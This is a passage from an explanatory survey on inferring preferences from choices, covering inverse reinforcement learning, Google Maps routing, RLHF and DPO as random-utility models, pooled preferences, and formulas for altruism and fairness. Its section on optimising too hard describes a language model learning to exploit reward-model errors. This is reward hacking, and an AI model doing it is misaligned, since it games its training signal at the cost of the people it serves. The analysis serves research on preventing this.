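Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough if their transitions or discount factors differ in the right way, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into one that can be calculated. With n states, each environment leaves n unknown values, making 2n in total. Each state-action pair gives one equation, because both environments must imply the same reward for it. The data determine the reward up to an added constant,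 which no choice can reveal, exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent (that is, when their matrix has rank 2n − 1). If only the discount factor differs, the actions must lead to sufficiently different places, as the traveller's do.

An observer who can design the environments may need only a few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer who can choose any transitions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn the reward as fully as theory allows. When the aim is to identify altruism, different groups of people can serve as the different environments.

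These results are vulnerable to estimation error. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, and Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are nearly dependent, small errors in the data become large errors in the reward. The results also assume that the reward stays the same. If a patient traveller and an impatient one differ in how much they like the sea, the method would misread that difference as information about one shared reward.

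The third is that some things are beyond anyone's control. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather or the stock market, no number of environments will identify the reward. Someone who is miserable in the rain can't show it by choosing less rain. This doesn't make predictions of what people will do any worse, but it matters a great deal for measuring how well off they are.

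Identifying the exact reward is often unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two experts will produce the best behaviour in a third environment, even if it differs from the experts' own reward.

### Preferences or mistakes?

So far the chooser has followed the logit rule. The problem becomes much worse if the observer does not know how people turn preferences into actions. Under the logit rule, for example, choice probabilities depend only on k × utility, so reversing the signs of both k and utility leaves them unchanged. A person with k = 1 who values each dollar of their own at 1 and each dollar of a stranger's at 0.57 will split the $10 menu equally 73% of the time. So will a person with k = −1 and the opposite preferences, who wants both themselves and the stranger to lose money but tends to pick whatever they like least.

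*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises this. It splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour completely still can't recover both parts from it alone, because any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half of the largest possible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can be wrong in each of them.

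Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations do very well by this measure:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
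- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time.

Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more lines, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its opposite.

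Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the shortest description of someone's behaviour happened to use their real preferences, the true account would be about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would still give no reason to choose it.

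Economists rule out the person with k = −1 whenever they assume that k is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption comes from the economist, not from the data. They call such assumptions normative and think that people share many of them, which would explain why we often agree about who is making a mistake. Ruling out absurd cases does not settle harder questions, such as whether someone who smokes every day and says they want to quit prefers smoking.

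### Modelling particular biases

One reply is to model people's known biases and infer them together with their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

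Evans and colleagues give the example of two people walking to lunch. Alice prefers a vegetarian café, but she takes the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but expects the temptation, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes ordinary rationality plus noise has trouble interpreting either route. Evans and colleagues' program instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable different combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise are, given the route.

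In one test a person chose donuts twice and the café once, making a detour round a donut shop on the way to the café. A model without temptation concluded that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also chose the café. This is weak support for the model, because the margin of error was 7 points and the judges may have been evenly split. A clearer result came from 120 people who had already seen the person favour the café. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Other participants, who lacked that background, more often mentioned a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open.

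The method can separate preferences from biases only because Evans and colleagues decided in advance which biases were possible. It counts Alice's lunch as a lapse because the model is built on the assumption that her undiscounted preferences are her real ones. Many people would accept that assumption, but a record of her walks could not have established it.

Evidence other than choices can also help, such as Loewenstein and colleagues' ratings of how satisfied people expected to be. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In some settings the reward is so obvious that the observer can take it as given and infer beliefs instead. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred what the servers believed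 about their chances with each direction of serve.

### Slightly wrong models

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives a test for whether a model tolerates an error, assuming unlimited data. It does if and only if the chooser's real behaviour is what the model would predict for a reward equivalent to the chooser's true one. Two rewards might count as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way.

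An error about precision is harmless when it only rescales the rewards. But if a reward has a fixed unit, such as the dollar in the $10 example, the error shifts the altruism weight instead.

An error about the discount factor can do much more harm. Suppose the analyst studying the first traveller knows the true rewards for staying, 0 and 1, but sets γ to 0.95 when it is really 0.9. The analyst then infers a reward of −1 for going to the coast and 2 for returning, when the true rewards are 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0.99 gives −9 and 10. All three combinations of γ and rewards reproduce the traveller's choices perfectly, so the data cannot reveal the error.

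Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extended the analysis from whether an error does harm to how much harm it does. They derived exact conditions for the error in the inferred reward to stay below a chosen limit, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. A roughly accurate model of people may therefore give a very inaccurate picture of what they want, though the result does not establish how often this happens.

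### Attitudes to risk

People often care about more than their average total reward, although it is common to assume otherwise. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would take the €50 if their wallet were empty but gamble if they already had €1,000. Standard methods can't represent this because they assume that choices depend on the current state and not on past winnings.

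In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the agent maximises the average of U(total reward), where U is a rising curve. A straight line means the agent is indifferent to risk, a curve that flattens means it avoids risk, and one that steepens means it seeks risk. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with money at stake, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. The sample is tiny and the participants only described what they would do, but the result suggests that the standard assumption fails even in very simple problems.

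Lazzati and Metelli assume the reward is known when they learn U. Even so, behaviour in a single environment leaves much of U undetermined. If the gamble is a coin flip for €150 or nothing and U(0) = 0, someone who takes the safe €50 reveals only that U(50) is at least half of U(150), and nothing about U near €1,000. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour but have no best policy in common once the transitions or the rewards change.

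Ambiguity about risk attitudes can do harm even when the environment stays the same, because a policy that is almost perfect according to one utility curve that fits the person's behaviour can be far from the best according to another. An imitator can avoid this problem by copying the behaviour directly, but copying doesn't show how good a different policy would be for that person. Observing the person in more environments narrows the range of curves. However, Lazzati and Metelli's proof that this can single out one curve assumes that the observer sees the person's best choices for every possible combination of transitions and rewards, which no real experiment could provide.

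## How is an estimated utility function used to train an agent?

To train an agent from people's choices, engineers usually collect the choices, fit a reward function to them, search for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible, and check the policy on choices they left out of the fitting. For the $10 menu, the search is simple because a machine with w = 0.57 only has to compare two totals. In larger problems, the search may find policies that score well under the estimated reward but nobody would want.

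### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied these steps to the world's roads. Their data were two weeks of trips by people who had navigation switched on. They removed trips with loops or poor GPS signals, fitted the reward to 110 million trips and kept 10 million from other dates for testing. Each state is one of about 200 million road segments, and each action is a turn onto the next segment.

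To compute the reward, a small neural network scores each turn from features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and road type, and the model adds a separate number for every connection in the road network. These numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. To fit the reward, Barnes and colleagues assumed that drivers follow the smooth Bellman equation for the next ten segments and plan to take the best route after that. This method was slightly more accurate than the maximum-entropy method and trained 70% faster, though the final model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. The finished system looks up the stored rewards and returns the route with the highest total, rather than choosing one at random.

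The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The main measure was how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took.

| | Baseline | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drives worldwide, exact match | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Drives worldwide, average overlap | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Mopeds and scooters in nine cities, exact match | 44.8% | 55.6% |

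The reported gains of 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers are therefore relative increases in exact matches. Overlap rose much less, which suggests that many of the baseline's failures were small detours. The test measures agreement with past travellers, some of whom were presumably following a suggested route, so it doesn't show whether people liked the new routes better.

It is also unclear how much of the learned reward reflects preference. In the nine test cities, the neural network alone raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 46.3%, and adding the numbers for individual connections raised them to 50.3%. Some of those numbers improve the recommendations by correcting mistakes in the map, not by capturing drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for driving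 through the gate.

### When is copying enough?

A standard route-finding program can use the same reward function to plan a route to any destination. A machine that copied drivers directly would need a different rule for each destination, because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going.

Errors can also build up when an agent copies behaviour. After one wrong turn, the agent may reach a place where the recorded drivers never went, so it has nothing to copy. Barnes and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a journey could quadruple the loss. By contrast, an agent with a reward function can plan again from wherever it ends up.

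These advantages disappear, and copying takes less work, when decisions involve few steps and the records already cover the situations the machine will face. In Google Maps, even the learned rewards were partly local, since a reward attached to one gate in Nottingham doesn't help with a gate in Cairo. Barnes and colleagues trained separate models for different regions, and each predicted routes less well outside its own.

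### Human feedback as a random utility model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, starts by showing people a prompt with two replies and asking which is better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes their choices with a random utility model with Gumbel shocks. The chance of picking reply A over reply B therefore follows the logit rule with k fixed at 1, and depends only on the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). Machine learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is typically a language model with a small final layer that outputs a single number. Engineers fit it by maximum likelihood, as they would fit w. A whole reply counts as one action, so the fit needs no Bellman equation.

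The next step is to train the language model to maximise

average reward − c × distance from the original model,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give the replies it gives. The best policy has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / c).

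This policy is again a logit rule, with each reply weighted by the probability the model gave it before this training. There are too many possible replies to list, so engineers approximate the policy with reinforcement learning, which is hard to tune.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. Taking logs of the formula for the best policy and subtracting one reply from another gives

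r(A) − r(B) = c × log(new A / old A) − c × log(new B / old B),

where "new A" is the new probability of reply A. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 cancels. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself until it makes people's choices as likely as possible. Suppose that the model used to give each reply 20% of the time and now gives A 30% and B 11%. With c = 1, the implied difference in reward is log 1.5 − log 0.55, or about 1, so the model fits people who prefer A 73% of the time.

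With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two methods lead to the same policy, but they can differ a lot in practice. In an experiment by Shirali and colleagues with simulated annotators, a separate reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs correctly, while the reward implied by DPO ranked 67.4% correctly.

### Pooling people who disagree

Both methods normally fit one reward to everyone's choices. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 3 units of utility for 40% of people, and worse by 1.5 for the other 60%. On average A is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.3. The first group picks A 95.3% of the time and the second 18.2%, so A is chosen in only 49% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted difference is the log-odds of that share, about −0.04, so the reward model wrongly ranks B above A. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more certain but doesn't correct the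 ranking.

The error arises because the logit curve flattens. A preference of 3 units already produces the same choice 95% of the time, so a preference of 30 can add only 5 percentage points. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a more extreme case, in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and the other 30% are strongly against it. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons, however much the minority would suffer from it. *The Sign Estimator* also shows that, when the differences between replies are normally distributed, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's tastes in which the most decisive people get the least weight.

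Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility of a "mythical" user. When there are more than two replies, this user ranks them by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the engineers included. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups, raising the share of a third reply in the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two replies DPO ranks higher. Shirali and colleagues also estimated the utilities behind 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 20% of the questions and the top answer in 9%.

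How bad can it get? Gölz and colleagues put every utility between 0 and 1 and compare the best achievable average with the one a method delivers. If each person makes one comparison, then for any method there is a population where the ratio is at least

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case the method achieves about 40% of the possible average utility. For large k, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this bound, and can grow exponentially in k when the policy has to stay close to the original model. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound by looking for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in the pooled comparisons. But the bound only covers worst cases, and even the method with the best worst-case guarantee would choose B in the 40/60 example, because B wins 51% of the time.

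DPO makes the reward implicit, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this still does not settle whose preferences should count.

Pooled choices may not fit any single reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the log-odds of each choice equal a difference in reward, they must sum to zero around the cycle, but here they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. The cycle comes from counting choices instead of adding up utilities, since average utilities can't form one. Dong and colleagues show that a richer representation of the replies doesn't necessarily improve a reward model, because a model that can tell more replies apart encounters more cycles. In their tests on simulated data and three real datasets, a representation of intermediate size often fitted best.

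### Correcting the pooled estimate

Gölz et al. and Shirali et al. both prove that single choices by anonymous people cannot, in general, reveal the average utility. Any correction therefore needs an extra assumption or extra data.

Aouad and colleagues also assume that tastes are spread symmetrically around their average. An option that is better on average then wins more than half of its comparisons, so they choose the reward that ranks the winner above the loser in the most comparisons, ignoring the size of the difference in reward. They tested this on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and used a language model to generate the personas' preferences between replies. The angle between the estimated and true average tastes fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from about 12% to 8%. The personas'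 tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. It still fails in the 40/60 example, where the better reply loses most comparisons.

Asking the same person again gives information about how strong their preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, have each person make the same comparison d times. If A wins W of them, one of their estimators scores the person as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. For someone who picks A with probability p, the average score is

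(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + … + (pᵈ − qᵈ)/d, with q = 1 − p.

The infinite series sums to log(p/q), the person's true difference in utility. In the 40/60 example, the population average is −0.02 with one answer per person, −0.006 with four and +0.013 with five, so five answers are enough to get the sign right. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers per person needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. For a simpler estimator that forces each person's score into the allowed range, the number needed grows with 1/gap².

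Such data are scarce. LM Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but someone who remembers their first answer will probably give it again.

Shirali and colleagues use panels to recover how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose that five people judge each pair, two from the first group and three from the second, and the engineers keep only unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are the product of the five people's individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their utility differences, 2 × 3 − 3 × 1.5 = 1.5. Dividing by five gives the correct average difference, 0.3. However, a panel like this would agree only about once in 150 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that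 with more than three types of people, any consistent method of DPO's kind must discard the verdicts on which people disagree.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B, a language model, with three simulated types of people who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively. It raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. This required extra judgements, because they were drawn for each pair until all three types agreed. Fitting a reward for each type and averaging the rewards would waste fewer judgements, but it requires knowing who belongs to which type.

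Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use how long people take to decide in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In their model, noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold, and does so faster when the difference in utility is larger. A quick answer therefore indicates a strong preference. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and prove that the average of these weighted choices equals the average utility difference for any mix of people. They estimate the threshold mainly from the quickest answers.

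In simulations, the error of estimates based on both choices and response times kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of choice-only estimates levelled off. Another test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The angle between the estimated and target preferences was under 4° with response times and between 6° and 7° without them, so the choice-only estimate was already close. When people choose between long replies, they would spend much of the response time reading, which the basic model leaves out.

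These corrections assume that everyone has the same precision. Suppose that the 40% in the example actually prefer A by only 1.5, but choose with twice the precision of the others. They would still pick A 95.3% of the time, but the true average would be 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.3. The pooled sign would then be right, and a method that "corrected" it to +0.3 would be wrong. As with repeated rounds of the $10 menu, asking the same question again can't distinguish precision from strength of preference. Response times could in principle help to separate them, but Echenique and colleagues' main estimator assumes a common threshold, which amounts to a common precision.

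A method that counts how strongly people prefer something also gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine preferences once each person's are known. Picking a person at random and doing what that person wants gives nobody a reason to lie. The paper also shows how to maximise average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

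### Optimising too hard

Even a reward model that is right about nearly everything can lead to a bad policy. Suppose that a language model gives an ordinary reply 60% of the time, a good one 39.9% of the time, and a bizarre one 0.1% of the time. Their true utilities are 0, 1 and −4. The reward model gets the first two right, but gives the bizarre reply +4, because almost nobody ever compared it with anything. The formula for the best policy then gives the following results as the penalty weight c falls:

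| Penalty weight c | Share of bizarre replies | Average learned reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 2.28 | −1.37 |

Gentle optimisation helps, because it mostly shifts probability from the ordinary reply to the good one. With stronger optimisation, the model learns to give the bizarre reply, which the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The learned reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the original model's replies would reveal little either, because the bizarre reply would hardly ever appear in them.

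Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2023. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Dong and colleagues note that the divergence followed smooth curves as the optimisation became stronger. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with DPO, so doing without a separate reward model does not prevent the problem. These experiments used models much weaker than today's, so the exact curves may not hold for current ones.

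The simplest remedy is to increase c or stop training early. In the table this avoids the disaster but also gives up some of the possible gain, and an engineer who sees only the learned reward cannot tell where to stop. Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a reply only if they all score it highly. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Engineers can also collect new comparisons of the trained model's replies and refit the reward. At c = 1, the bizarre reply makes up 3% of the output, so people would soon see it and reject it. Each round takes more human time, however, and the method works only for faults that people can recognise.

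Engineers can sometimes rule out the worst errors in advance. For example, Barnes and colleagues required every reward in their road network to be zero or negative, because if a loop had a positive total reward, the best route would be to circle it forever.

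## What forms can concern for others take in a utility function?

The formula own payoff + w × other's payoff gives the same weight to a stranger's dollar whether the stranger is rich or poor, kind or cruel. Few people weigh others' payoffs so uniformly, so economists and psychologists have proposed several other formulas. In those below, x is the chooser's own payoff and y is the other person's.

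### One weight for every situation

Linear altruism, x + wy, goes back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 called the weight w a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Because w is fixed, the formula can't describe someone who is kind in one situation and spiteful in another, but people behave this way in two standard experiments. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the division, and then both get nothing. Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness note in their 2024 review *Social Preferences* that the same people may give money away as dictators, which requires a positive w, and reject low offers in the ultimatum game, which requires a negative one.

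Linear altruism also rules out partial gifts. Giving away a dollar lowers a dictator's utility by 1 and raises it by w, so a dictator should keep everything if w is below 1 and give everything if w is above 1.

Psychologists often use an angle instead of a weight and call it social value orientation. They plot the chooser's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, and the angle θ is the direction in which the chooser would most like to move:

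utility = x cos θ + y sin θ.

For anyone who values their own money, w = tan θ, so a weight of 0.57 is an angle of about 30°. A selfish person is at 0°, someone who maximises the total is at 45°, and someone who tries to widen their lead is at −45°. The angle can describe a person who cares only about the other's payoff, at 90°, which no finite w can represent. In other respects, it has the same limits as linear altruism. Fehr and Charness leave these measures out of their review of estimates because the measures cannot identify a dislike of inequality. Someone who always evens out payoffs and someone who always maximises the total can end up with similar angles.

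### Different weights when ahead and behind

Loewenstein and colleagues got a close fit to people's satisfaction ratings with a formula that treats being behind and being ahead separately. Let the shortfall be y − x for someone who is behind, and the lead be x − y for someone who is ahead, with each equal to zero otherwise. Apart from a constant, the formula is

utility = b₁x + b₂ × shortfall + b₃ × shortfall² + b₄ × lead + b₅ × lead².

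Satisfaction typically fell steeply as the shortfall grew and gently as the lead grew. Both curves flattened, so the first dollar of difference mattered more than the tenth. In disputes with someone they disliked, people could enjoy being ahead, which makes b₄ positive. The formula is unsafe for larger stakes because its squared terms eventually turn a falling curve upwards, so beyond some point a larger shortfall would increase predicted satisfaction.

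A decade later, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used a simpler version without the squares:

utility = x − α × shortfall − β × lead.

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt. Someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a person who has less. Someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider this implausible, so they keep β below 1. They also assume that β is not negative and that α is at least as large as β, but they put no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 would pay $1 to make a richer person lose $1.25.

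This formula can explain both generous dictators and rejected offers. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.6. When the sum is $10, an offer of $3 leaves a shortfall of $4 and is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so this person rejects it for 0. As a dictator, the same person gives away half. A gift of $3 is harder to explain, because a dictator with β below 0.5 should keep everything and one with β above 0.5 should split equally. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that explaining some dictators' gifts requires a nonlinear function. Their formula also rules out paying to help someone who is already better off.

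In 2002, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put several of these ideas into one formula by giving the other person's payoff a weight of ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind:

utility = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when ahead, and (1 − σ)x + σy when behind.

Inequity aversion is the case with ρ = β and σ = −α. For a competitive person, both weights are negative. Charness and Rabin favour positive weights with ρ at least as large as σ, which they call social-welfare preferences. A person with these preferences wants everyone to have more, and cares most about whoever has least. They would never pay to lower anyone's payoff, so these preferences cannot explain why people reject low offers.

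Charness and Rabin argue that rejected offers in the ultimatum game are poor evidence of envy. Players can hurt the other player only in a way that also reduces inequality, and only right after that player has treated them badly, so revenge and envy would lead to the same behaviour.

### Partial gifts and the price of giving

Someone who gives away $3 of $10 seems to value the stranger's first dollars more than later ones. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, represent this with a standard formula from economics that has constant elasticity of substitution:

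utility = (a xʳ + (1 − a) yʳ)^(1/r).

The share a, between 0 and 1, measures selfishness. The exponent r, which is at most 1, measures how willing the person is to accept unequal payoffs for a higher total. At r = 1 the formula is linear altruism. As r falls towards minus infinity, utility approaches the smaller of the two payoffs, and in the limit the person always equalises them.

A gift of $3 from $10 is consistent with a = 0.60 and r = 0.5, a = 0.70 and r near 0, or a = 0.84 and r = −1, so it doesn't determine both numbers. Changing the price of giving distinguishes these cases. If the stranger receives $2 for every dollar given up, people with these three pairs of values give up $4.62, $3.00 and $2.33 respectively. The person with r = 0.5 gives up more because giving is cheaper, while the person with r = −1 gives up less because the stranger still ends up with more. Andreoni and Miller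 varied the price this way, using tokens worth different amounts to the two people.

The formula rules out any willingness to pay to make someone else poorer. In two-person choices it resembles social-welfare preferences, but it is smooth, whereas Charness and Rabin's formula has a kink at equal payoffs. If the price of giving changes slightly, a person described by the smooth formula should change their gift slightly, while a person described by the kinked one should often keep splitting the payoffs equally.

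### Reciprocity and Kantian morality

All the formulas above depend only on who ends up with what. In two of Charness and Rabin's games, a player received 400 regardless and decided which of two others would get 1,200 and which would get a small amount. In 83% of cases, the deciding player gave the small amount to the player whose greedy first move had led to the choice. This happened whether the small amount was 100 or 200.

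The simplest way to represent reciprocity is to subtract a number from both ρ and σ when the other person has misbehaved. If ρ is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.5, the weight becomes −0.1 and the person goes from kind to mildly spiteful. The analyst still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model uses people's beliefs about each other's intentions. Its utility function includes the product of how kind a person thinks the other is being and how kind they are in return, so utility rises when they answer kindness with kindness or hostility with hostility. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out because such models are much harder to apply, and Rabin's covers only two people.

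Experimenters can distinguish reciprocity from envy by having a computer draw the offers in an ultimatum game at random, so that a low offer reflects nobody's intention. An envious person should still reject a low offer, but a purely reciprocal person should accept it because there is nobody to punish.

Another possibility is that people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, give this motive a weight κ between 0 and 1. If π(mine, yours) is my payoff when we use those two strategies, then

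utility = (1 − κ) × π(mine, yours) + κ × π(mine, mine).

Someone with κ = 0 is selfish, while someone with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if both people did it. This follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow, which rules out making an exception for oneself even when the other person has already made one.

Suppose two people can each contribute $2 to a project that pays each of them $5, but only if both contribute. One of them knows that the other won't. An altruist in this position keeps the $2, because contributing would help nobody. For a Kantian, contributing is worth −2(1 − κ) + 3κ, which is positive if κ is above 0.4, so a Kantian may give up the $2 even though this benefits no one.

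Alger and Weibull also offer an evolutionary reason to expect such people. They assume that preferences spread when they bring higher payoffs, and that people cannot see one another's preferences. Evolution then favours a κ equal to the tendency of people with the same preferences to meet each other. If people meet at random, this κ is zero, so evolution favours selfish preferences.

### Which choices separate the forms?

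As the table shows, choosing ($7, $7) over ($10, $0) fits almost every form. Its fit with the Kantian form assumes that a coin toss decides which of the two people chooses.

| Form | Takes ($7, $7) over ($10, $0) if | Takes ($7, $7) over ($8, $12) if |
|---|---|---|
| Linear altruism | w > 0.43 | w < −0.2 |
| Social value orientation | angle above 23° | angle below −11° |
| Inequity aversion | β > 0.3 | α > 0.25 |
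| Social-welfare preferences | ρ > 0.3 | never |
| Constant elasticity | a < 0.7 at r = 1; any a < 1 at r ≤ 0 | never |
| Kantian | κ > 0.43 | never |

The conditions for altruism and guilt are the same. When ahead, a guilty person puts a weight of β on the other's dollar and 1 − β on their own. At β = 0.3, the ratio of these weights is 3/7, which is also the threshold for the altruism weight w. So if every option leaves the chooser ahead or level, their choice cannot distinguish guilt from altruism.

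The Kantian has the same threshold. Choosing the equal split costs $3 half the time, or $1.50 on average. Each person expects $7 if both follow that rule and $5 if neither does, a difference of $2. The Kantian therefore splits equally if 2κ exceeds 1.5(1 − κ), which means κ is above 3/7. Kantians and altruists behave alike whenever the effect of one person's choice doesn't depend on what the other does, so telling them apart requires a situation like the joint project, where it does depend on that.

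In the menu of ($7, $7) and ($8, $12), the second option leaves the chooser behind. An altruist takes ($8, $12), which is better for both people, while someone with α above 0.25 gives up a dollar to avoid being $4 behind. A selfish person also takes ($8, $12), so distinguishing altruists from selfish people requires the original menu as well.

Someone who splits equally in the original menu and then takes ($8, $12) could still be an altruist, have social-welfare preferences, or feel guilt but little envy. A choice between ($7, $7) and ($6, $12) helps distinguish these possibilities. An altruist gives up $1 to choose ($6, $12) if w is above 0.2, which includes every altruist who passed the 0.43 threshold. Someone with social-welfare preferences does so if σ is above 1/6, and someone motivated only by guilt never does.

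Many other menus reveal little about a person's motives, because people with different motives would choose the same option. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, programmed four computer characters with different motives and asked people to predict their choices. When one option gave the character 4 more and the other player 2 less, the utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters all took it every time. Fehr and Charness say that identifying the forms of concern for others takes many menus, including some in which both people's payoffs rise or fall together.

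Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students choices like these. In one, the student held 10 tokens, another person held 130, and the student chose how much every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Anyone with constant-elasticity preferences should choose 10 cents. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone with α above 1/12 should choose 0, because each extra cent does more harm through envy than good through income. Seven students chose less than 10 cents, but their average was 5 cents, and only one student chose 0 in any of the five choices of this kind. These in-between answers fit neither formula. A dislike of being behind that grew faster than the gap would explain them, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it grows more slowly. Some of the answers may be noise.

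Even perfect data from every possible menu may leave the motive open. Consider two people:

- One has an altruism weight of 0.25, guilt of 0.25 and no envy.
- One has an altruism weight of 0.67, envy of 0.33 and no guilt.

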